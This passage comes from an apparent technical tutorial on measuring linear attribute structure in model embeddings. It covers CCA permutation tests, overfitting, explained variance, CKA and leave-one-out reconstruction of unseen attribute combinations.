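The 1s in step 4 stand for the true pairing. If the labels had nothing to do with the embeddings, the true order would be just another random order. With 100 shuffles, it would have a 1/101 chance of scoring highest, so the p-value cannot be lower than 0.0099, however far the true score exceeds the shuffled ones. Guo and colleagues used 100 shuffles for sentences and viewers, so their "p < 0.01" is the smallest value the test could return. They used 50 for words, where the minimum is 0.0196. A p-value of 0.001 requires at least 999 shuffles.

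A low p-value only rules out that labels and embeddings are unrelated, which is a weak claim when there are thousands of items. In the film data, a first correlation of 0.15 would very probably exceed all 100 shuffled scores, even though it represents only about 2% shared variance and is partly due to overfitting. A correlation of 0.89 with the OpenAI vectors would also exceed them all, so the two results would have the same p-value. Neither correlation is an estimate of the true one. It is more useful to measure how far the score for the unshuffled data is from the shuffled scores, ideally after removing the inflation caused by overfitting.

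The test also assumes that the items are interchangeable, which words are not. "Weightier", "weightiest" and "weightily" have similar vectors because they share a root, and they also share the suffixes "t" and "y". If most words with a rare suffix come from two or three roots, CCA can link the suffix to the meaning of those roots. Ordinary shuffling scatters the labels across unrelated words, so the baseline lacks this effect and the true pairing looks better than it should. Winkler, Renaud and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation inference for canonical correlation analysis*, recommend allowing only shuffles that respect such groupings. This is difficult for suffixes because word families differ in size, so one can't simply swap their labels.

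### After the first correlation

With 47 attributes there are 47 correlations. Winkler and colleagues show that comparing each with its counterpart from shuffled data is valid only for the first.

Suppose that one strong link exists between attributes and embeddings and everything else is noise. The first correlation picks up the link, and the second is the largest that CCA can find in the remaining noise. In a shuffled copy, even the first correlation is noise, so the second is only the second-largest noise correlation. The test therefore compares the largest noise correlation in the real data with the second-largest in each shuffled copy, and the real one tends to look significant. Shuffling whole rows simulates data with no link at all, but the question about the second correlation is whether any link exists beyond the first.

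Their remedy tests the correlations one at a time. The analyst first runs CCA and replaces the columns of each table with its canonical variables, the weighted sums that CCA found. To test the second correlation, the analyst drops the first pair of canonical variables, shuffles the rest and runs CCA again. To test the third, the analyst drops the first two pairs, and so on. Each final p-value is the largest so far, so a weak correlation can't be more significant than a stronger one before it. Testing stops at the first correlation that is not significant.

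When shuffling the data, the analyst must keep the directions in the wider table that have no partner in the other table. In a simulation with 100 observations, 16 variables in one table, 20 in the other and no real link between them, leaving out the four unpartnered directions produced a false alarm for the first correlation in 91% of datasets. This matters a great deal for embeddings, because SBERT vectors compared with 47 attributes have 337 unpartnered directions.

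With those directions included, each of the first six correlations produced a false alarm under plain shuffling in 4 to 5% of datasets, about the rate expected from a 5% threshold. But 18.3% of datasets had at least one false alarm. The full stepwise procedure reduced this to 4.7%.

Winkler and colleagues also compare two test statistics, the largest remaining correlation and Wilks' statistic, which pools all the remaining correlations. When they planted a single link in the data, the largest correlation detected it 58% of the time and Wilks' statistic 42%. When they spread weaker links over half of the smaller table's variables, the largest correlation detected them 37% of the time and Wilks' statistic 83%. A table of 81 suffixes probably resembles the second case more, so Wilks' statistic seems the better choice.

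They also show that removing unwanted variables before CCA can make the shuffling test unreliable. For example, an analyst might subtract the predicted effect of sentence length from both tables. This makes the rows dependent on each other, so shuffling them no longer gives a fair baseline. In a simulation with 100 observations and 15 unwanted variables, the false alarm rate reached 84%. The problem shrinks with more data, and the rate was 7.7% in a similar simulation with 1,000 observations. The fix is to convert the adjusted data to a smaller set of interchangeable rows and shuffle those.

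### How many items are enough

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated data with a known link and checked how well CCA recovered it. Recovery depended mainly on the number of items per column, counting the columns of both tables. CCA needed fewer items per column when the true correlation was stronger. At a true correlation of 0.3, it needed about 50 to detect the link 90% of the time and keep the errors in the correlation and the weights below 10%.

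The film viewers, with 102 items per column, meet that standard, and the words and suffixes, with 40, are close. The sentences fall short unless their true correlations are much higher than 0.3, which is quite possible for labels like "theatre name" that appear directly in the text. The simulations also assumed normally distributed data and a single link, and Helmer and colleagues expect several links to require even more data.

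CCA can find a statistically significant link even when there are too few items to estimate its weights reliably. Helmer and colleagues ran CCA on brain scans and behavioural measures from 948 people, with 100 columns in each table, or under 5 people per column. The permutation test gave p = 0.001, but the weights from two separate halves of the sample were barely alike. With 20,000 people from another study, the weights became stable and the correlation settled near 0.5. The SBERT design has 5.7 items per column, which is much closer to the first case, so there is little reason to trust its CCA weights even if the embeddings and attributes are certainly linked.

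They also collected 100 canonical correlations from 31 published papers on brains and behaviour. The number of people per column alone explained most of the variation in these correlations ($R^2$ = 0.83), even though the papers studied different people, scans and behaviours. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability test of canonical correlation analysis for studying brain‐behavior relationships*, drew random subgroups from 936 volunteers and likewise found that stable results need both enough people per variable and a strong enough correlation.

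### Subtypes of depression

A study of depression shows how serious this problem can be. In 2017, Drysdale and colleagues used CCA to relate brain connectivity to symptoms and reported four biological subtypes of depression, which predicted who would respond to magnetic stimulation of the brain. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, followed the same procedure with 187 other patients. They kept the 150 of 37,675 connectivity measures that correlated best with any of 17 symptoms, then ran CCA.

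The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.97. The permutation test gave p-values of 0.64 and 0.99, so shuffled symptoms often produced correlations this high. When Dinga and colleagues fitted the weights on nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the rest, the average correlations were 0.07 and −0.07. Leaving out a single patient was enough to change the results greatly.

For 187 patients, 150 measures and 17 symptoms, the Wachter formula puts the highest canonical correlation expected from pure noise at 0.99, even before accounting for how the measures were selected. Selection raises it further by picking measures that happen to match the symptoms in this particular sample. A standard significance formula that ignored the selection gave p < 0.0001. Dinga and colleagues got a sensible answer because they repeated the selection in every shuffle. Likewise, anyone who tries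 twelve layers of a language model and tests the one with the best score needs to repeat the choice of layer in every shuffle.

The replication doesn't prove that the original subtypes were wrong. Its patients were less severely ill, and some had anxiety without depression. Drysdale and colleagues also had some indirect support for the subtypes from 92 patients they had held back, but they had not tested the correlations on those patients. With so many variables, a correlation near 1 was not evidence of a real relationship.

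### Held-out scores, ridge penalties and fewer dimensions

The most direct remedy is to score held-out items, the same check that exposed the problem in the depression data. The analyst fits $w$ and $v$ on some items, computes $Aw$ and $Uv$ for the rest, and correlates the two. Unrelated data then score around zero on average, however many coordinates there are. The score tends to be too low, because weights fitted to limited data are imperfect. Helmer and colleagues found that held-out correlations underestimate the true correlation by about as much as in-sample correlations overestimate it, so reporting both gives a rough range for the true value. Words from one family, or sentences from one conversation, should stay on the same side of the split, because otherwise the held-out items won't really be new.

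Splitting the data also makes the fitting harder. Half of the 2,458 sentences is 1,229, fewer than the 1,536 coordinates of an OpenAI vector, so every correlation in the training half is 1 and the weights are not unique. Fitting on nine tenths of the sentences avoids this but still leaves only 1.4 sentences per coordinate. Overfitting would not inflate the held-out correlations, but they might be low because the weights would be mostly noise.

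Ridge CCA, the remedy for nearly redundant columns, also produces better weights here. Wells and colleagues replace $S_{UU}$ with $(1-c)\,S_{UU}+cI$, and $S_{AA}$ likewise, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $c$ lies between 0 and 1. Setting $c=0$ gives ordinary CCA. Setting $c=1$ removes the covariances within each table and gives partial least squares, which maximises covariance instead of correlation. In simulations based on data about gut bacteria, choosing the penalty by its held-out score usually did nearly as well as the best possible choice. Wells and colleagues also found correlations easier to recover than weights, so the weights can still be wrong when the held-out score is good.

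Large penalties can also make wrong weights look stable from sample to sample. Helmer and colleagues found that partial least squares pulls the weights toward the direction in which the data vary most, even when the link between the two datasets lies elsewhere.

Other penalties push most weights to exactly zero, or assume that most pairs of variables are unrelated once the others are known. Wells and colleagues prefer the second kind for their biological data, where each column is a particular enzyme or metabolite. That assumption is harder to justify for embeddings, whose axes are largely arbitrary. Rotating an embedding changes which weights are zero but does not affect the ridge solution.

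The third option, from *SVCCA*, is to keep only the embedding's high-variance directions, or principal components. Reducing the vectors to 100 components would lower the noise ceiling for the 47 attributes to about 0.34, from 0.87 for OpenAI and 1 for Llama. But if an attribute lies in a low-variance direction, the reduction discards it, and the score drops for a reason unrelated to linearity. Helmer and colleagues advise against using a fixed number of components. In their largest dataset, the correlation stopped improving after 20 to 40 components of the brain data.

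For Llama, Guo and colleagues suggest random projections, which replace the coordinates with a smaller number of random mixtures and roughly preserve the distances between items. But an attribute readable from one faint direction would be mixed with everything else, so principal components or a ridge penalty seem more promising. With any of these methods, the analyst should set the penalty or the number of components using only the training items, and compute the final score on items not used in that choice.

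More data would also lower the noise ceiling, but long vectors require a lot of it. For OpenAI vectors and 47 attributes, it would take roughly 53,000 labelled sentences to lower the ceiling to 0.2, about the level of the word and suffix data.

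## What a high linearity score does and does not show

With unlimited data, chance cannot raise the score, and a canonical correlation of 1 means that a linear function of the embeddings gives some linear combination of the attributes exactly. If there are as many correlations of 1 as independent attributes, each attribute can be computed separately in this way. A high linearity score establishes only this property, called linear decodability.

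A high first correlation alone shows even less. The combination that can be read from the embedding might be "female" minus half of "retired", for example, even if neither attribute can be read by itself.

### An axis for every combination

Take the attributes "female" and "royal" again, and let men, women, kings and queens be equally common. This time the embedding is a lookup table that gives each combination its own axis:

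| Item | Female | Royal | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 0 | 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| woman | 1 | 0 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| king | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| queen | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A classifier that had learned to tell the four kinds apart would produce output like this. "Female" is the sum of the second and fourth coordinates, and "royal" is the sum of the third and fourth, so both canonical correlations are 1.

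The additive model fits much less well. The embeddings have a total variance of 3/4, spread equally over three directions. One direction separates female from male, and another separates royal from common. The third separates men and queens from women and kings. This is an interaction, which no sum of a "female" vector and a "royal" vector can reproduce, so the additive model explains 2/3 of the variance.

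The additive model does even worse at predicting an unseen combination. If we know only the first three embeddings, it predicts "queen" by the familiar parallelogram rule, "king" minus "man" plus "woman". The result, (−1, 1, 1, 0), has a cosine of 0 with the true embedding and is closer to "woman" and "king" than to "queen". If the fit had included "queen", its fitted vector would have had a cosine of 0.87 with the true one, so a decent fit to known combinations does not guarantee a good prediction for a new one.

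With more values per attribute, the gap between the two measures widens. Two attributes with $k$ equally common values each have $k^2$ combinations, and a lookup table spreads them over $k^2-1$ directions of equal variance. Each attribute accounts for $k-1$ of those directions, so

$$\text{explained share}=\frac{2(k-1)}{k^2-1}=\frac{2}{k+1}.$$

For $k=10$, the share is about 18%, but all 18 canonical correlations are still 1. With ten yes-or-no attributes, the share is 10/1023, or about 1%.

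Without additivity, a linear classifier can also fail to read attributes off new combinations. Suppose we train one for "female" on men, women and kings. The fourth coordinate is 0 for all of them, so the training data give no information about its weight. Least squares with the smallest possible weights sets that weight to 0, which leaves only the constant term for a queen. The prediction is 1/3 for "female" and likewise 1/3 for "royal", so the classifiers label queens as men. Weights that work for all four combinations exist, but the first three combinations don't determine them. In an additive embedding, any linear function that fits the first three combinations exactly is also right about the fourth.

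*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) turns this observation into a theorem about yes-or-no attributes. It considers linear classifiers that learn from a small permitted set of combinations, for example one starting combination and those that differ from it in a single attribute. If the classifiers are right about every other combination, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set they learned from, then the embeddings must be additive and the directions for different attributes must be at right angles. Requiring identical probabilities is a strong condition, which the paper calls an idealisation. Still, the theorem requires much more of an embedding than decodability does.

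Trained networks can have a milder version of the lookup table's problem. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained image classifiers on pairs of attributes such as shape and colour, and varied how many of the possible combinations appeared in training. When about a quarter appeared, linear classifiers could already read both attributes off the embeddings with 100% accuracy, but the explained share passed 0.8 only when more than three quarters appeared. Accuracy on unseen combinations was 60 to 80% in the middle range and above 90% on most datasets at the top.

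Interactions may not entirely explain the low explained shares in the middle range. The calculation used individual images, which also varied in properties such as position and background, and any trace of these properties in the embeddings would count as unexplained. The errors on unseen combinations are better evidence that decodability came before additivity.

### A faint attribute

An embedding can also score 1 while containing very little of the attribute. Let $a$ be +1 for half of the items and −1 for the rest, and let $z$ be unrelated content with variance 1:

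$$u=(0.1\,a,\ z).$$

Multiplying the first coordinate by 10 recovers $a$ exactly, so the canonical correlation is 1. But that coordinate has a variance of only 0.01, so the attribute explains $0.01/1.01$ of the total variance, just under 1%. Changing an item's label moves its embedding by 0.2, while two random items typically differ by about 1.4 in $z$, so the attribute would have little effect on a search for similar items.

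CCA compares the attribute's signal with the noise that the weighted sum cannot cancel, not with the rest of the embedding. Adding noise of variance 0.01 to the first coordinate would lower the correlation to 0.71 and hardly change anything else.

The explained share is low here because the embeddings contain content that nobody has labelled. Averaging the embeddings of all items with the same label would remove that content. In the lookup table, the share is low because of the interaction, which averaging does not remove, since all queens already have the same embedding.

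Large vision models show a similar gap. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested DINOv3, an image model from Meta, on computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. The attributes were twelve numbers giving the positions of these figures. A linear function of the 768 embedding coordinates predicted the positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88. In the other direction, the positions explained only 18% of the variance of the embeddings. The gap was wider in larger models. From the smallest to the largest of three versions of DINOv3, the $R^2$ for predicting positions rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the share of embedding variance that the positions explained fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

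An explained share of 18% is weaker evidence against linearity than it seems, because twelve numbers can't account for every direction of a 768-dimensional embedding. Kutluozen and colleagues note that $r$ independent attributes can explain at most the variance in the $r$ largest principal components. In one of their two drawing styles, this maximum was 61%, and the positions explained 21%, about a third of it. They also left out the figures' skin colour and the directions people faced. In addition, a position that the model encodes along a curve counts as partly unexplained.

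Dividing by the ceiling makes models easier to compare, but it can hide interactions. In the lookup table with two attributes, the two largest of three equal components hold 2/3 of the variance. The explained share is also 2/3, so the ratio is 1 even though the embedding's parallelogram fails completely.

Kutluozen and colleagues also ran a simulation that suggests why a trained network might leave an attribute faint. They trained networks to report two numbers through a final linear layer. Every network learned to do this perfectly, but the explained share was 0.78 with ordinary training and 0.99 when training penalised large weights. Under ordinary training, a faint direction works as well as a strong one, but reading it takes large weights, so the penalty favours making the direction stronger.

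### What a low score rules out

The inference is more reliable in the opposite direction. Suppose an embedding is exactly a constant plus a sum of attribute vectors, and the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Then for each attribute $j$ there are weights $v_j$ that give 1 when applied to that attribute's vector and 0 when applied to every other attribute's vector. Applying them to an item's embedding gives

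$$u_i\cdot v_j=a_{ij}+\text{constant},$$

which is the item's label. Every attribute is decodable, and every canonical correlation is 1. A lower score on sound labels therefore shows that the embedding is not an exact sum of independent attribute vectors.

If the attribute vectors are not linearly independent, some attributes may not be readable from the embeddings. But the first canonical correlation is still 1 as long as the embeddings vary, because every coordinate is a weighted sum of attributes.

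Real embeddings are never exactly additive, so a bound is more useful. As Kornblith and colleagues showed, the explained share is an average of squared canonical correlations, weighted by variance. When the embedding has more dimensions than there are attributes, the directions left without a partner enter this average as zeros. An average can't exceed its largest member, so

$$\text{explained share}\le\rho_1^2 .$$

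For the film viewers in Guo and colleagues' study, the first canonical correlation was probably around 0.4. If so, gender and age can explain at most about 16% of the variance between individual viewers. Averages over groups of viewers may fit much better, because individual tastes largely cancel out.

Low values further down the list of correlations are weaker evidence. If one coordinate is $10a$ plus noise of variance 1 and the other is $0.5b$ plus the same amount of noise, the correlations are 0.995 and 0.447. The second is low because $b$ has a much smaller effect than $a$, but the two attributes together still explain 98% of the variance.

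### Three ways to weight the same comparison

Kornblith and colleagues compare several measures in a way that makes the role of variance explicit. They wanted to compare two neural networks, but the formulas work equally well for attributes and embeddings. First find the principal components of both tables. Let $\alpha_i$ be the variance of the $i$th component of $A$, $\lambda_j$ the variance of the $j$th component of $U$, and $c_{ij}$ the squared correlation between the two. With $n$ independent attributes and at least as many coordinates, the measures are

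$$\text{mean squared canonical correlation}=\frac1n\sum_{i,j}c_{ij},$$

$$\text{explained share}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_j\,c_{ij}}{\sum_j\lambda_j},$$

$$\text{linear CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\alpha_i\lambda_j\,c_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\alpha_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}} .$$

All three measures add up the same squared correlations. The first weights every direction equally. The second, the $R^2$ from regressing the embeddings on the attributes, gives more weight to directions in which the embeddings vary more. The third, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), gives more weight to the high-variance directions of both the embeddings and the attributes.

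CKA can be computed from pairs of items. Each pair has a dot product between the items' centred label rows, which is high if they have many labels in common, and another between their centred embeddings. CKA is the cosine similarity between the list of label dot products and the list of embedding dot products, so it is high when items with similar labels have similar embeddings.

The next table shows all three measures for the examples so far. The first two rows use the noisy two-attribute embedding from the explanation of CCA, where $u_1$ is $2a$ plus noise and $u_2$ is $b$ plus noise.

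| Embedding | Mean squared canonical correlation | Explained share | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two noisy attributes | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Same, with $u_2$ multiplied by 10 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Lookup table, two values each | 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Lookup table, ten values each | 1 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Faint attribute, $(0.1a,\ z)$ | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Exact sum, $(10a,\ b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |

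The last row shows why CKA is not a test of additivity. The embedding is an exact sum of attribute vectors, but the vector for $a$ is ten times as long as the vector for $b$. Two items that differ only in $a$ are therefore much further apart than two that differ only in $b$, while the labels treat both differences as equal. CKA also depends on how the labels are coded. Coding "female" as 0 or 10 instead of 0 or 1 would change the CKA but not the other two measures.

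CKA became popular because it did very well on a layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten copies of a small image network from different random starts, then tried to match each layer in one copy to the same layer in another. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4%, and mean squared canonical correlation 10.6%, which is about chance for nine layers. On Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, CCA also did well, and in some settings better than CKA. These results are a good reason to use CKA for matching layers of image networks, but little reason to prefer it for attributes, where a privacy audit may need to find a faint but perfectly readable trace of someone's gender.

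### Discounting minor directions

Two variants of CCA are designed to keep minor directions from counting as much as major ones. One, SVCCA, drops the smallest principal components before running CCA. *SVCCA* motivates this with a reference table of 50 dimensions and two networks of 200 dimensions that each contain all 50. The other 150 dimensions are noise in one network and useful content in the other. Plain CCA gives the same result for both networks, 50 correlations of 1. If the noise is small enough, dropping the smallest components removes it, which makes it possible to distinguish the two networks.

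But in the faint-attribute example, $z$ accounts for 99.01% of the variance, so the usual 99% threshold discards the coordinate that contains $a$, and the score drops from 1 to 0. If the amplitude were 0.11 instead of 0.1, both coordinates would be kept and the score would be 1. The formula in the paper's appendix sums singular values instead of their squares, which would keep both coordinates in either case. The method also can't help with the lookup table, where the interaction has as much variance as each attribute.

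Projection-weighted CCA keeps every direction but replaces the plain mean of the correlations with a weighted one. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, noticed that many canonical correlations between a network and its final state kept changing long after its performance had settled. They concluded that those directions were probably noise. Their weight for the $i$th correlation is

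$$w_i\propto\sum_j\left|h_i\cdot z_j\right| ,$$

where $h_i$ is the canonical variable, scaled to length 1, and the $z_j$ are the original columns of one table. A canonical variable that accounts for more of the original columns gets more weight. In a test with artificial data, the plain mean underestimated the shared structure as the number of noise dimensions grew, and the weighted mean stayed fairly stable.

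If we take the weights from the embedding's columns, the weighted mean for the two noisy attributes is 0.82, and it falls to 0.73 when $u_2$ grows tenfold, so it does respond to variance. But the score is 1 for both the lookup table and the faint attribute, because any weighted average of ones is 1. The weights cover only the directions paired with the attributes and leave out the rest of the embedding, however large it is.

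Kornblith and colleagues show that projection-weighted CCA becomes regression $R^2$ if both the dot products and the correlations are squared and the weights come from the table with fewer columns. Embeddings usually have more columns than the attribute matrix, so the embedding directions with no matching attribute direction have to be included with a correlation of 0. The result is the share of the embeddings' variance that the attributes explain, which seems a better measure for anyone who wants to weight by variance.

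### Choosing a measure

One might conclude that the explained share is simply a better measure than the canonical correlations, but there is a serious argument for ignoring scale. Many models, including GPT-2, choose an output $y$ for an input $x$ with probability proportional to $\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding and $g(y)$ a vector for the output. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, compare two such models that always give the same probabilities. For any two outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

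$$\log\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=\bigl(g(y_1)-g(y_2)\bigr)\cdot f(x),$$

and it must be equal in both models. With enough different outputs, these equations determine one embedding from the other up to an invertible linear map.

Two models can therefore behave identically even if one's embeddings are a stretched version of the other's. Exactly additive embeddings stay additive when stretched, because stretching a sum is the same as stretching each part and adding the results. But an explained share below 1 can change. If we shrink the interaction direction of the lookup table to a tenth of its length, the explained share rises from 67% to 99.5%, while the canonical correlations stay at 1. A matching change to the output vectors $g(y)$ leaves every prediction unchanged, so the model's behaviour does not determine an intermediate explained share, which describes the geometry of the embedding.

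This argument applies only to the embeddings that feed directly into the output step, and only when the probabilities are exactly equal. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that two models can have almost the same probabilities, by the standard measure, while no linear map even approximately relates their embeddings. They also found large differences between the embeddings of image classifiers that performed about equally well.

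The choice of measure therefore depends on what someone wants to do with the embeddings. Canonical correlations are appropriate for finding out whether a company's vectors reveal its users' ages, because an attacker can amplify a faint direction. The explained share is better for finding out how much of the vectors age accounts for, or how much subtracting an "age" vector would change them. CKA is suited to checking whether a search for similar users would tend to return people with similar labels. None of the three shows whether a sum of attribute vectors can predict a combination that was missing from the data. That requires a test that leaves some combinations out.

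### Readable is not the same as used

None of these measures shows that a model uses an attribute. Suppose the next layer of a network multiplies the coordinate $0.1a$ by zero. The attribute then has no effect on what the network does, but its canonical correlation with the embedding is still 1.

An attribute can be readable from an untrained network, because some weighted sum of enough random nonlinear functions of an input will approximate almost any smooth property of that input. In the simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, an untrained network about 100 units wide was enough to read the two underlying numbers almost perfectly, although these numbers explained only about 20% of the variance in wide networks. A carefully tuned linear function predicted the positions of people and animals from an untrained copy of DINOv3 with an $R^2$ of 0.66, well below the result for the trained model.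 It is therefore useful to compare any high score with the score from the same test on an untrained copy of the model. Shuffling the labels is not a substitute, since an untrained network's embeddings still depend on the input.

Decodability may also be too common to single out the attributes that matter. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports that linear functions could decode the attribute in 1,445 of 1,620 cases in language models doing arithmetic. The directions for most pairs of attributes aligned more closely than chance would predict, partly because related attributes depend on the same digits. A linear function may therefore decode one attribute well by using a direction that the model uses for another.

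Testing whether the model uses an attribute requires an intervention, such as changing an embedding along the attribute's direction and checking whether the model's output changes accordingly. Kutluozen and colleagues expect such interventions to work on familiar inputs but to become less reliable on new combinations when the attribute accounts for little of the embedding. They have not tested this prediction.

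## Predicting the embeddings of unseen attribute combinations

CCA starts from the embeddings and looks for the labels in them. The second step of the test, leave-one-out reconstruction, goes from the labels to the embeddings. Guo and colleagues carry it out as follows:

1. Remove row $i$ from both tables, which leaves $A_{-i}$ and $U_{-i}$.
2. Find the attribute vectors $X$ that bring $A_{-i}X$ closest to $U_{-i}$ by least squares.
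3. Predict the missing embedding as $\hat u_i=a_iX$, the sum of the vectors for that row's attributes.
4. Compare $\hat u_i$ with the real embedding $u_i$.

They repeat this for every row and average the scores. In the four-word table from the introduction, leaving out "queen" gives the prediction (6, 6), and the real embedding is (6.2, 5.8). If we keep "queen" in the fit, the fitted value is (6.15, 5.85), which is four times closer but is not a prediction.

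Testing predictions for an unseen combination of attributes requires leaving out every sentence with that combination. The 2,458 sentences in the previous examples have only 90 different combinations of labels, so if only one sentence were left out, the fit would typically still include dozens of others with the same labels. Guo and colleagues therefore average the embeddings of the sentences that share each combination and leave out one average at a time.

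There is a shortcut that avoids refitting. If $e_i$ is the error for row $i$ when every row is in the fit, the leave-one-out error is

$$\frac{e_i}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=a_i\,(A^\top A)^{+}a_i^\top ,$$

where $+$ marks the pseudo-inverse. The number $h_i$ is the row's leverage, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the fitted value for a row depends on that row's own embedding. When every possible combination appears exactly once, each row's leverage is the number of independent columns divided by the number of rows.

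| Design | Rows | Independent columns | Leverage | Held-out error ÷ fitted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four words | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Film viewers by gender and age | 14 | 8 | 0.57 | 2.3 |
| Sentences from 10 subjects, 10 verbs, 10 objects | 1,000 | 28 | 0.028 | 1.03 |

The last design comes from the 2023 paper by Guo and colleagues, who built sentences like "The cat sat on the mat". Leaving out one of a thousand such sentences barely changes the fit, so the held-out score is nearly the same as the ordinary one. A harder test would fit only 28 sentences, one starting sentence and the 27 that differ from it in a single part, and predict the other 972. Exactly additive embeddings would pass both tests, but in real embeddings any noise or interaction in those 28 sentences would carry over into the predictions instead of averaging out.

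### Attribute vectors that are not unique

Every film viewer in the data has one gender and one age group. Adding any vector to both gender vectors and subtracting it from all seven age vectors leaves every sum unchanged, so infinitely many sets of attribute vectors fit equally well.

The 2023 paper gives the solution as $X=(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top U$, which exists only if the columns of $A$ are linearly independent. They aren't independent for either the gender-and-age table or the thousand sentences, so the software presumably computed the general pseudo-inverse. This gives the best-fitting solution whose entries have the smallest sum of squares.

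This choice doesn't harm predictions, but it makes individual vectors hard to interpret. With all 14 groups in the table, the two gender vectors must have the same sum as the seven age vectors, so the average gender vector is 7/9 of the average embedding and the average age vector is 2/9 of it. This split arises only because there are fewer genders than age groups. Someone who subtracted the "woman" vector to protect privacy would mostly remove what all viewers' embeddings have in common.

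Lecture notes from Purdue University show that, in a small table of this kind, the data determine the sum of the effects for any cell and the difference between two effects of the same kind, but not the separate effects. "Woman" minus "man" is therefore the same vector in every best-fitting solution, and it is the one to use for removing gender.

### Combinations that no fit can predict

According to *Chapter 16 Gauss-Markov Theory*, an online statistics text, a left-out row can be predicted only if its labels are a weighted sum of the labels of the remaining rows. "Queen" meets this condition because its labels equal those of "king" plus "woman" minus "man". If "woman" is also left out, no remaining word is female, so the data do not determine a "female" vector.

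The pseudo-inverse raises no error when this happens. It assigns the unseen attribute a vector of zeros, so the prediction for "queen" is the embedding of "king". The problem can also arise when every attribute appears in the remaining data. Suppose the only remaining groups are boys under 18 and women over 55, and we want to predict girls under 18. The pseudo-inverse returns the point halfway between the two known groups, which looks reasonable but has no evidence to support it.

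These are exactly the rows with a leverage of 1, for which the shortcut formula divides by zero, so they are easy to find beforehand and leave out of the average. For words, Guo and colleagues describe a filter that drops any word whose root occurs fewer than three times, which should leave at least two other words for estimating each root.

### Squared error, cosine similarity and Hits@k

The squared error $\|\hat u_i-u_i\|^2$ is the most direct measure, but it depends on the scale of the embeddings. Halving every embedding cuts the error to a quarter without improving anything. To compare models, we can divide by the error of a trivial prediction, the mean $\bar u_{-i}$ of the other rows:

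$$\text{held-out share}=1-\frac{\sum_i\|\hat u_i-u_i\|^2}{\sum_i\|\bar u_{-i}-u_i\|^2}.$$

A perfect prediction scores 100%, guessing the mean scores 0%, and predictions worse than the mean score below 0%. For the lookup table with two values per attribute, the explained share is 67% but the held-out share is −200%.

Cosine similarity ignores length, so (3, 3) would be as good a prediction for "queen" as (6, 6). This can hide a flaw in the model. The labelled sentences have three or four attributes each, and the attribute matrix $A$ has no constant column, so the attribute vectors must also supply whatever all sentence embeddings have in common. If each vector supplies a third of that common part, sentences with four attributes get a third too much of it. The excess increases the squared error but barely changes the cosine. Adding a column of ones to $A$ fixes this flaw.

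Hits@k is the share of predictions that have the true embedding among their $k$ nearest candidates. It depends on the number of candidates and how close together they are. Random guessing gets a Hits@1 of 7% with 14 groups of viewers but 0.4% with 241. A prediction that is far off still counts as a hit if the other candidates are further away, and a tiny error can cause a miss when candidates are nearly identical.

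Predictions from shuffled labels can score slightly worse than random guessing. With 90 sentence groups, guessing would give a Hits@5 of 5.6%, but Guo and colleagues got 4 to 5% from shuffled labels. This is probably because each prediction is built from every embedding except the right one, which tends to move the prediction away from it.

### When all embeddings share a direction

Cosine similarity has a more serious problem. Suppose each embedding is $u_i=m+d_i$, a vector $m$ common to all items plus a deviation $d_i$ of its own. Let $m$ have squared length $M$ and each deviation squared length $D$. Two items with unrelated deviations then have a cosine of $M/(M+D)$. A predictor that knows nothing about the item and always answers $m$ does better still:

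$$\cos(m,u_i)=\sqrt{\frac{M}{M+D}} .$$

With $M=100$ and $D=1$, unrelated items have a cosine of 0.990 and the ignorant predictor gets 0.995.

Embeddings from real models can have cosines close to 1 even when they are paired at random. *The False Resonance* (2026) took 1,000 random pairs of recordings from each of six datasets and found cosines of 0.92 to 0.98 between their embeddings from emotion2vec, a model of emotion in speech. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) reports that two randomly chosen words have an average cosine of almost 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. When Guo and colleagues tested an untrained copy of the language model BERT, their predictions had a mean cosine of 0.9884 with the true labels and 0.9882 with shuffled ones.

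To allow for this, Guo and colleagues use a normalised cosine,

$$\frac{\text{real}-\text{permuted}}{1-\text{permuted}} ,$$

which is the improvement over shuffled labels as a fraction of the largest possible improvement. For untrained BERT it is about 0.02. They also report the improvement as a percentage of the permuted score, which is harder to interpret. If shuffled labels already score 0.91, even perfect predictions would be an improvement of only 10%.

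The alternative is centring, which means subtracting the mean embedding from both the prediction and the true embedding before taking the cosine. In a leave-one-out test the mean should come from the other rows. The two remedies don't give the same answer. Suppose the attributes correctly predict a quarter of the squared length of the deviations, and shuffled labels predict nothing beyond $m$:

| $M/D$ | Cosine, shuffled labels | Cosine, true labels | Normalised cosine | Centred cosine |
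|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.791 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.9950 | 0.9963 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

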